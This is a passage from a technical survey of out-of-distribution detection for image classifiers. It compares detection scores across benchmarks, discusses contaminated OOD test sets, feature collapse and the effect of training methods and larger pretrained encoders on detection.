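| k-th nearest neighbor | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
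| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| OpenGAN | 0.537 | 0.546 | 0.660 | 0.679 | – | – |

ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the energy. OpenGAN is the only method here that uses a second model. It trains a generator and a discriminator on the classifier's features and uses the discriminator's output as the score. The benchmark includes no conformal method, but conformal calibration would hardly change a score's AUROC.

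Several rankings reverse between datasets. ASH is much worse than the MSP on CIFAR-10 but is the best score in the table on ImageNet. The neighbor score is the best for near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it does worse than the MSP on near-OOD inputs and better on far-OOD inputs. Far-OOD inputs can also be harder to detect than near-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100, the MSP has a lower AUROC for digits, textures and scenes than for the near-OOD object photographs.

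Averages over a group of datasets hide further differences. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) reports that, for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the MSP's AUROC was 0.928 on iNaturalist and 0.884 on Textures, while the Mahalanobis score did better on Textures (0.793) than on iNaturalist (0.750). A different mix of OOD images could therefore change the gap between the two scores considerably.

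### TriScore and other recent results

Gursoy and Mansard tested 15 existing scores and their own, TriScore, on four ImageNet networks in 2026. TriScore combines three signals from the frozen network:

1. The energy, after subtracting the average logits of ID images.
2. How close the prediction is to changing. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four, and $g$ is the gradient of this gap with respect to late features, then $\Delta^2/\lVert g\rVert^2$ estimates the squared distance the features would have to move to close the gap.
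3. How much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

TriScore standardizes each signal on ID data and gives more weight to signals that exceed their usual range. If $r_j$ is the amount by which signal $j$ exceeds a limit set on ID images, and zero otherwise, its weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/0.6}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/0.6}}$$

If one signal exceeds its limit by 1.2 standard deviations and the others stay below theirs, that signal gets 79% of the weight. If none exceeds its limit, all three get equal weight.

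The table shows the average of near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC. GEN is a score based on a generalized entropy of the class probabilities, and SCALE rescales the activations.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 0.806 | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.823 |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.921 | 0.707 | 0.773 | 0.807 |
| GEN | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.838 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
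| k-th nearest neighbor | 0.806 | 0.903 | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.835 |
| ViM | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.849 | 0.842 | 0.854 |
| SCALE | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.794 |
| TriScore | 0.800 | 0.893 | 0.800 | 0.814 | 0.827 |

CADRef, which compares features with the typical features of the predicted class, had the best mean, 0.871. TriScore ranked in the middle, behind seven existing scores. Its second signal adds little on ordinary images because it overlaps strongly with softmax confidence there. GEN did better than TriScore with a single pass through the network, while TriScore needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes.

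The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of score. SCALE was the best score on the ResNet-50 but did far worse than the MSP on both transformers. ASH fell from 0.870 on the ResNet-50 to 0.524 on the ViT-B/16, which is close to random guessing.

How a network was trained also affects detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 76%, the level ordinary training achieves, and then declined slightly. They link the decline to heavy regularization, which makes the largest logits of ID and OOD images overlap more.

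*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised its accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%. But it lowered the energy score's average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 0.945 to 0.835, and the MSP's from 0.934 to 0.878. Anyone who replaces a deployed network with a more accurate version therefore has to test the detector again.

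### Known objects in OOD test sets

Many "OOD" test images show objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet. Ignoring unclear cases, they found ImageNet objects in these shares of the images:

| OOD dataset | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---:|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
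| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the labels overlap, as with the Places class "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". Other images happen to contain an object from a known class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

These images can lower a better network's score. In one, a vision transformer confidently recognized oranges, an ImageNet class, behind a flying fox (a kind of bat), and the test counted this as a missed OOD input. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" for the same image with low confidence, and the test counted this as a success.

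A simple calculation shows the possible size of the effect. Suppose that a share $q$ of the OOD images really show known objects and get the same scores as ordinary ID images. If the detector's AUROC on the genuine OOD images is $A$, the test measures

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)A + \frac{q}{2}$$

At SSB-Hard's share of 41.6%, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.79 and an FPR95 of about 40%. The limit is probably less severe in practice, since partly hidden objects tend to look less normal than typical ID images. Still, SSB-Hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet.

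An unusually low FPR95 can also mean that a detector rejects images it should accept. On Textures, a perfect detector would accept about 24% of the images, because it should accept 95% of those that show ImageNet objects. The neighbor score of Sun and colleagues accepted only 10.9%, so it probably rejected many images of ImageNet objects, and the test counted those rejections as correct.

### NINCO

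Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid contamination, and they checked each of its 5,879 images. The table shows the average FPR95 over the dataset's 64 classes. "Pretrained" means that the network was first trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM | Neighbor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B, pretrained | 51.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 32.6% | 62.7% |
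| ViT-B, not pretrained | 69.5% | 68.1% | 60.0% | 57.1% | 69.4% | 73.6% |
| BiT, pretrained | 67.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% | 40.7% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 72.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 78.6% | 77.9% |

On the older OOD datasets, ViM was the best score for the pretrained ViT-B and relative Mahalanobis was sixth. On NINCO, the plain Mahalanobis score came first and the relative score second. Contamination may not explain the whole change, since NINCO also contains different classes. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images of known objects from Species, FPR95 on a vision transformer fell by 33.2 percentage points for the Mahalanobis score and 25.6 for the MSP, so the contaminated images had made the Mahalanobis score's lead look smaller.

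The averages combine classes with very different error rates. The pretrained ViT-B with the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with the ImageNet class "sea lion", and 84% of donuts, which they confuse with bagels.

Single-color images were again a problem. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every completely black image, while the MSP rejected them all. A covered or broken camera could produce such images.

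### ImageNet-OOD

OOD images often differ from the training images in style or source, and a detector may be reacting to those differences instead of to the change in class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to keep differences in style and source small. They selected 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same process as ImageNet. They excluded any class that contains or belongs to an ImageNet class, and all living things, because their categories overlap in confusing ways. Selecting classes by hand took 20 hours, and removing mislabeled images took another six.

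The table shows average AUROC for 13 convolutional networks.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| k-th nearest neighbor | 0.760 | 0.593 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |

ASH and ViM were clearly better than the MSP on OpenImage-O, but their lead disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. The best score tested, which was based on cosines, beat the MSP by only 0.009.

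Results on NINCO seem more favorable to the newer scores than results on ImageNet-OOD, but much of the difference comes from the networks tested. The largest gains on NINCO came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which the ImageNet-OOD tests did not include. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, on networks without this pretraining, only relative Mahalanobis and cosine scores improved on the MSP fairly consistently. The images also differ, since most NINCO classes are species and ImageNet-OOD has none.

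### Tuning on the type of input in the test

OpenOOD's separate validation images prevent the most direct form of tuning on the test data. The separation is weaker for ImageNet because its 1,763 validation images come from OpenImage-O, which is also a test dataset.

The risk is greatest for scores with sensitive settings. Wang, Vaze and Han found that the best activation cap for ReAct differed between OOD datasets. When they averaged over five settings, ReAct and ODIN were less stable than the maximum logit and energy. *DAVIS* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing its settings without OOD images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the search for settings on each benchmark, including a medical one, because most methods were tuned on CIFAR and ImageNet. This makes the comparison fairer, but someone deploying a detector without OOD examples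 could not repeat the search.

### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a closely related field, the unknown classes usually come from the same dataset as the known ones. For example, a network may be trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four used as unknowns. In OOD detection, the unknown classes usually come from another dataset. Wang, Vaze and Han tested methods from both fields on both tasks and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. With an ordinary ResNet-18, energy had an average AUROC of 0.945 for OOD detection and 0.903 for open-set recognition, compared with 0.934 and 0.889 for the MSP.

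Larger-scale experiments with ResNet-50 networks then tested new classes and new styles separately. The new-class tests used ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. The new-style tests kept the same classes but used corrupted images, artistic renderings and birds on different backgrounds.

| Score | New classes | New styles |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 0.807 | 0.755 |
| Maximum logit | 0.807 | 0.779 |
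| Energy | 0.807 | 0.781 |

Wang, Vaze and Han recommend the maximum logit and energy scores, which depend on the length of the feature vector. Their advantage came from detecting new styles, while all three scores were practically equal at detecting new classes. This agrees with the ImageNet-OOD results.

In the same study, Outlier Exposure, which retrains the network on OOD examples, was nearly perfect on the small OOD benchmarks but did worse than ordinary training overall on the large ones. Wang, Vaze and Han attribute much of its early success to overlap between its training examples and the test images.

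### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar style

Whether a detector should flag an image in a new style depends on the detector's purpose. Flagging a drawing of a dog is a false alarm if the network classifies it correctly, but useful if the network misclassifies it.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky illustrate such a false alarm with a photograph of an ostrich. By every score they examined, it initially ranked as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After they zoomed in, the network still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence, and the image ranked as more normal than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images by MSP, but only 83.7% by energy and 61.6% by ViM.

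The same happens on a larger scale with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renderings of ImageNet classes. In the first column below, all ImageNet-R images count as good and ImageNet-OOD images count as bad. In the second, ImageNet-R images that the network misclassifies also count as bad.

| Score | Known class or new class | Right or wrong prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 0.480 | 0.761 |
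| Maximum logit | 0.404 | 0.689 |
| Energy | 0.389 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.378 | 0.584 |
| ViM | 0.359 | 0.671 |
| k-th nearest neighbor | 0.369 | 0.527 |
| ASH | 0.462 | 0.717 |

Every score in the first column did worse than guessing. ViM usually gave a rendering of a known class a more anomalous score than an ordinary photograph of an unknown class. Many of the renderings were worth flagging, because the networks misclassified them. But the MSP was still the best at separating right predictions from wrong ones (second column).

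Some scores vary with image style even when the network is untrained. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that common scores computed on ResNet-50 networks with random weights flagged blurred images as OOD and rated noisy ones as normal. The scores could not distinguish ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet images, as expected given that the networks had learned no classes.

In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, corrupted images, renderings and a newly collected ImageNet test set count as ID. Including them lowered the AUROC of the MSP on near-OOD images from 0.760 to 0.608 and the ResNet-50's accuracy on ID images from 76.2% to 54.4%. The test counts a flag on any ID image as a false alarm, even though the network misclassifies many of these images.

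### Ordinary misclassifications

A detector can improve on an OOD benchmark by becoming worse at catching errors. Suppose the network classifies a share $a$ of the ID images correctly. Let $A_{\text{right}}$ be the AUROC for separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC for separating them from misclassified ones. The usual AUROC is a weighted average:

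$$A = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

With $a=0.8$, $A_{\text{right}}=0.85$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}=0.55$, the total is 0.79. If another score rates misclassified images as more normal, raising $A_{\text{wrong}}$ to 0.65, the total rises to 0.81. The second score has the higher total, although it is no better at protecting correct predictions and is more likely to let errors through.

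Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found this pattern on ImageNet-OOD. The maximum logit was slightly better than the MSP at detecting new classes (0.805 against 0.798), but worse when misclassified ImageNet images also counted as bad (0.841 against 0.869). The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, but the maximum logit rated more of the misclassified images as normal.

The medical benchmark of Bernhardt and colleagues tests only whether a score can find errors and includes no OOD inputs. Its six datasets include tissue samples, CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and photographs of the retina. To make the comparison fair, they used the same network design and dropout for all nine scores wherever possible. They left out ConfidNet's final fine-tuning step. Their main finding was that no score consistently beat the softmax baseline, and this held when they tested several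 of the scores on two other network designs.

Trust Score did well on some datasets but did clearly worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes were less well separated in feature space. Using an ensemble of networks raised accuracy (from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, for example) but did not consistently improve error detection.

The scores were still useful, with AUROC values above 0.75 on every dataset. But even with a threshold that flagged 20% of correct predictions, they missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. A hospital that sent every flagged image to a doctor would therefore create a lot of extra work and still miss many errors.

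### From a published AUROC to a working threshold

A published AUROC does not give the number of false alarms or misses at a particular threshold. A rough estimate can assume that ID and OOD scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and that the threshold flags 5% of ID inputs.

| AUROC | OOD inputs caught |
|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 75% |

Scores with almost the same AUROC can differ in how many in-distribution (ID) images they wrongly flag. On the ResNet-50 in Gursoy and Mansard's tests, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.821 and ViM 0.824, but to catch 95% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, ODIN would have to flag 58.2% of ID images and ViM 48.0%.

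Detection thresholds set on a benchmark do not transfer to deployment. The held-out in-distribution images used to set them should come from the place of use and include its normal variety of cameras, lighting and image processing. Otherwise the detector may flag many ordinary inputs that the network classifies correctly.

Confidence values also need to be checked locally. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two classifiers that made the same predictions and ranked them in the same order by confidence. The first gave accurate probabilities, while the second's confidence never fell below 0.9. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors, but a threshold of 0.8 would flag many of the first classifier's predictions and none of the second's.

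With labels for the local ID images, the deployer can count how many alarms fall on correct predictions and how many errors the detector misses. With 100 independent examples of the expected OOD inputs, the deployer can also estimate the miss rate on inputs like those examples, but not on other kinds. If the true miss rate is 20%, the estimate has a standard error of four percentage points.

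## Blind spots inherited from the network's features

If a network turns two inputs into the same features, no score computed only from those features can tell them apart. For any function $g$,

$$h(x) = h(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(h(x)) = g(h(x'))$$

Here $g$ can be a Mahalanobis distance, a neighbor distance, a feature residual or a second model trained on the features. It can also be the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or the energy, because the network computes its logits from the features. A conformal p-value converts such a score into a rank, so inputs with equal scores also get equal p-values.

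Different images can have the same features because each layer may discard information. A ReLU, for example, maps activations of −1 and −50 to 0. Ordinary training optimizes a network to separate its own classes, so it does little to preserve differences that do not help separate them.

### Overlapping features

Exact ties are probably rare in a network with hundreds of features. A more common problem is that OOD inputs get features that are also common among ID inputs. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of ID and OOD features, and let $\omega$ be the share of probability they have in common:

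$$\omega = \int \min\big(p(h),\,q(h)\big)\,dh$$

Now draw one ID and one OOD input at random. With probability $\omega^2$, both come from the common part, where any score puts them in the right order only half the time. The best possible results are therefore limited:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{\omega^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR95} \ge \omega - 0.05$$

With an overlap of 40%, no score on these features can have an AUROC above 0.92 or an FPR95 below 35%. With complete overlap, the limits are 0.5 and 95%, the same as guessing.

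Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs.

In a plot of the two main feature directions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The plot leaves out all the other directions, so the full feature vectors may overlap less. A different score might detect a difference that the Mahalanobis score missed.

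Researchers call this problem feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) cites it as a reason why distances and densities in feature space can fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs, and *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) says detection is impossible in principle when in-distribution and out-of-distribution points overlap. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks on a two-class toy dataset that were both about 99% accurate, although the features of one had collapsed.

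One remedy is to train the network under a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F\big(h(x_1),h(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $d_I$ and $d_F$ are distances between inputs and between features. A positive $K_L$ prevents two different inputs from getting the same features. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), such constraints reduced collapse and could improve detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not significantly improve it on more complex ones. Most of the benefit came from residual connections, which a ResNet already has. Training the network to also reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

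*Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that training on data from a single domain compresses a network's features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses directions that would reveal a change of domain. The proposed remedy, like the bi-Lipschitz constraint, requires retraining the network, in this case to reproduce part of what DINOv2 represents.

### Scores that use earlier layers or the input

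The argument that inputs with equal features get equal scores applies only partly to some methods. The 2018 Mahalanobis detector, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and SAFE all use earlier layers, and the original version of RED compares raw inputs. ODIN slightly changes the input before computing its score, so two inputs with the same features can get different scores if the network responds differently to the change.

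Suppose an early layer's two activations are (3, 1) for a cat and (3, 6) for a dog. If the later layers use only the first activation, they compute the same features for both, but a detector that uses both early activations can still separate them.

This doesn't guarantee detection, because early layers also preserve many ordinary differences, such as lighting and background. If the second activation varies between 0 and 10 among cats, the dog's value of 6 looks normal. The detector needs a difference that stands out from this variation, and ID images alone don't show which differences will matter.

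The GRAM score summarizes statistics of the activations from shallow to deep layers. Krumpl and colleagues ranked 21 scores on each of their 56 ResNet-50 networks, and GRAM's mean rank was 6.54, close to the 5.15 of the best score, SCALE. GRAM was notably robust on structurally simple images, such as MNIST digits and synthetic test patterns. The researchers suggest that the last layer may lose information about such images that earlier layers still contain. Near-OOD images were still the hardest group for most scores.

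A separate model of the raw images avoids the classifier's features but has its own blind spots. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Its loss was useful for detecting iNaturalist plants but failed badly on textures. The generator could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately, even though it had not trained on the texture dataset.

Even a perfect model of the ID data may not give the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on a perfect ID density model flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high values raises the AUROC to 0.921, but choosing that rule requires knowing which side the OOD inputs lie on.

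### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

A detector can fail because the features contain too little information or because the score uses that information badly. Li and colleagues tried to measure the two causes separately, using ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the out-of-distribution data.

For each pairing, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out examples. They call this reference classifier the Oracle, because a real detector would not have labeled examples of the OOD inputs it will receive. They attribute the Oracle's remaining error to "indistinguishable features".

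They also gave the Mahalanobis score some help. They ran a principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and chose the number that gave the best AUROC. They attribute the improvement to removing "irrelevant features", meaning directions that add variation without helping to detect this OOD dataset. The total error then splits into three parts:

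$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{Oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{Oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Each $A$ is an AUROC. If the plain score had an AUROC of 0.70, the score on selected directions 0.82 and the Oracle 0.90, the total error of 0.30 would consist of 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.08 from other causes.

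In the tests, selecting directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. On the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the Oracle. Much of the error therefore came from the score not using information that the features contained.

The best directions depended on the OOD data. On the ViT-S/16, the 32 main directions of the combined ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD features improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are also meant to limit the effect of unhelpful directions, but they use only ID data. On the transformers, they did little better than the plain Mahalanobis score, or did worse.

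### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues call the Oracle's shortfall "irreducible" and say that no OOD detection method can remove it. The experiment does not prove this, because the Oracle is linear. The best possible score on a given set of features is the density ratio $q(h)/p(h)$. A linear classifier can reproduce this ratio's ranking only in special cases, such as two Gaussians with the same covariance.

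Suppose there is one feature, with two equally common ID classes close to 0 and 6 and all OOD inputs close to 3. A linear score can only rank inputs in increasing or decreasing order of this feature, so it always ranks half of the ID inputs as more suspicious than the OOD inputs. The Oracle's AUROC would be 0.5, and half of the possible error would count as irreducible. But the distance to the nearest class mean separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly. The Mahalanobis score is also nonlinear, so the Oracle does not strictly limit even the score it is used to evaluate.

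The overlap formula shows what the Oracle can prove. If any classifier reaches an AUROC of $A$ on the features, their overlap can be at most

$$\omega \le \sqrt{2(1-A)}$$

An AUROC of 0.95 therefore means that the overlap is at most about 32%. The overlap could be zero, since a better classifier might separate the features perfectly. A small training set could lower the Oracle's AUROC further.

However, the Oracle may overestimate how well a detector can do without OOD examples. It is trained and tested on the same OOD dataset, so it can exploit differences in image style unrelated to the new classes. The limit also applies only to the last layer's features, and a score computed from earlier layers might do better.

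The Oracle is still a useful benchmark. On ImageNet-OOD, it always outperformed six existing scores, including the MSP, energy, ViM and both Mahalanobis scores. Someone with examples of the expected OOD inputs could run the same test, preferably with a nonlinear classifier as well. If neither the Oracle nor the nonlinear classifier can separate the examples from ID inputs, another score on the same features is unlikely to help.

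### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on logits have a further problem. A classifier learns which label is likely, assuming that the input belongs to one of its classes. A detector needs the probability that this assumption is false. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, that probability is

$$P(\mathrm{OOD} \mid h) = \frac{\pi\, q(h)}{\pi\, q(h) + (1-\pi)\,p(h)}$$

Training on ID images alone gives the classifier no information about $q$. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is OOD, and show that either can be high when the other is low.

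Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label may be correct. The networks were more uncertain about these images than about other in-distribution (ID) images. When Li and colleagues restricted the ID data to these images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6.

The opposite error occurs when the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar object. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to distinguish automobiles from trucks. It labeled many dogs as trucks with high confidence, and its confidence values for these dogs overlapped those for real trucks. On the ImageNet networks, logit scores did about as well as guessing on the "striped" class of Textures. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for the MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy.

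Krumpl and colleagues measured how closely different scores follow classification errors. The table shows each score's AUROC averaged over their 56 networks. The first column is for separating right from wrong predictions on ID images. The other two are for separating OOD images from ID images that the network classified correctly or incorrectly.

| Score | Right or wrong prediction | OOD against correctly classified ID | OOD against misclassified ID |
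|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| k-th nearest neighbor | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) often failed to separate misclassified in-distribution images from out-of-distribution images. GRAM did not have this problem, but it detected misclassifications no better than chance. A user who wants to detect both misclassifications and out-of-distribution inputs may therefore need two scores.

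Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the SNLI dataset, four logit scores had FPR95 values between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than guessing. But SNLI has the same three labels as BART's training data, and the main difference is that its sentences come from image captions. If OOD means a new class, as it usually does in the image benchmarks, SNLI is ID data in an unfamiliar style, and a detector may be right to accept it. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, the four scores' FPR95 values are between 82.6% and 88.4% in the results table, but they are given as above 92% in the paper's text.

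### Hybrid scores and other repairs

Combining distances and logits should help if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the normalized Mahalanobis score to the normalized MSP. The sum improved detection of Textures on some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another hybrid, did not consistently outperform the MSP and Mahalanobis scores either.

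A hybrid can make better use of the information in the features, but it cannot add any. Both of its parts are functions of $h(x)$, so two inputs with the same features still get the same total score.

The same is true of a Bayesian model placed on top of frozen features, which considers many possible final layers and becomes uncertain when they disagree. Li and colleagues fitted one to ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more ID training data, the plausible final layers became more alike, and OOD detection got worse until it approached that of a single ordinary layer. More data can determine which label the model should give without showing whether the input belongs to any of the classes.

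Retraining with OOD examples can change the features, but the result depends on which examples are used. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. The network recognized bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more closely. In another test, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes but reduced accuracy on familiar classes in an altered style by more than ten percentage points.

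### Larger pretrained encoders

A network trained on more varied data is more likely to represent differences outside the classes of the current task. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks of increasing size and found that larger ones generally had less error from indistinguishable features. On ImageNet-OOD, this error fell very slowly as the networks grew. It was still above 5% for the largest network, a ViT-G/14 pretrained with DINOv2 on a huge collection of images, so the Oracle's AUROC was below 0.95.

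The available scores did worse than that. On the same network and OOD data, logit scores had FPR95 values between 44.8% and 56.2%. Selecting the best directions for the Mahalanobis score closed much of its gap to the Oracle, so irrelevant features remained a problem even at this size.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) gives a more favorable picture. The study compares two detectors on frozen image and language encoders, neither of which uses class labels. The global detector is a Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID features. The local detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features to estimate how their density changes around each point. Let $s(h)$ be the gradient of the log density. ReSCOPED computes

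$$T(h) = \frac{\lVert s(h)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla s(h)}$$

and flags inputs whose value of $T$ is unusual for ID data. For a standard Gaussian with $m$ features, $s(h) = -h$ and $T = \lVert h\rVert^2/m$. Typical points have a value near 1. The center has a value of 0, so the detector would flag it even though the density is highest there. With many features, random draws almost never fall close to the center.

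The hardest image tests used 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the SSB-Hard and NINCO datasets as near-OOD data. The table shows average AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3.

| Encoder | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

Both detectors improved, and the difference between them almost disappeared. Language encoders showed a similar pattern. With movie reviews as ID data and other kinds of text as OOD data, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.939 on the smallest Qwen3 model, and ReSCOPED had 0.764. On the largest, with 4 billion parameters, they had 0.951 and 0.949.

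Fine-tuning may matter less than it once did. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the large frozen DINOv3, nearly the same as the Mahalanobis score achieved on the transformer fine-tuned by Ren and colleagues.

The blind spots may remain despite this convergence, since two detectors can have the same AUROC because they miss the same inputs. Both still had an AUROC of only about 0.88 on the hardest image tests. Larger encoders were not better on every test. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell slightly as encoder size increased, from 0.997 to 0.983. The study covers only two kinds of detector and recommends tests on other detectors and harder changes in the data.

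The two studies are compatible, because Li and colleagues mainly object to classifiers trained only on the ID classes, while DINOv3 learned from a much broader collection of images without class labels. In both studies, better features help, but substantial errors remain on near-OOD images.

### One architecture, many training methods

Comparisons between encoders usually change the architecture, the size and the training data together. The 56 ResNet-50 networks of Krumpl and colleagues differ only in their training method. These are some of the results, with AUROC averaged over all 21 scores and eight OOD datasets:

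| Training method | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.15% | 0.745 |
| Original recipe | 76.19% | 0.891 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37% | 0.790 |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 0.841 |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 0.897 |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 0.847 |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 0.757 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 |

AugMix combines several altered versions of an image, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. The timm and TorchVision recipes combine several techniques to raise accuracy. TorchVision 2 produced the most accurate network, but its average AUROC was about equal to that of an adversarially trained network with 56% accuracy.

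Networks with nearly the same accuracy could also differ widely in detection performance. Those trained with Mixup and AugMix did, and those trained with the two timm recipes differed even more. Contrastive training greatly improved detection with the nearest-neighbor score in tests by Sun and colleagues, but here it gave low average performance across all the scores.

AUROC rose with accuracy among networks less accurate than the original recipe's (rank correlation 0.38) and fell slightly among the more accurate ones (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, which makes a classifier harder to fool but lowers its accuracy, so the rise may not generalize to other kinds of training.

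Krumpl and colleagues examined why some recipes made detection worse. With iNaturalist as the OOD data, the FPR95 values were:

| Score | Original recipe | Mixup | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

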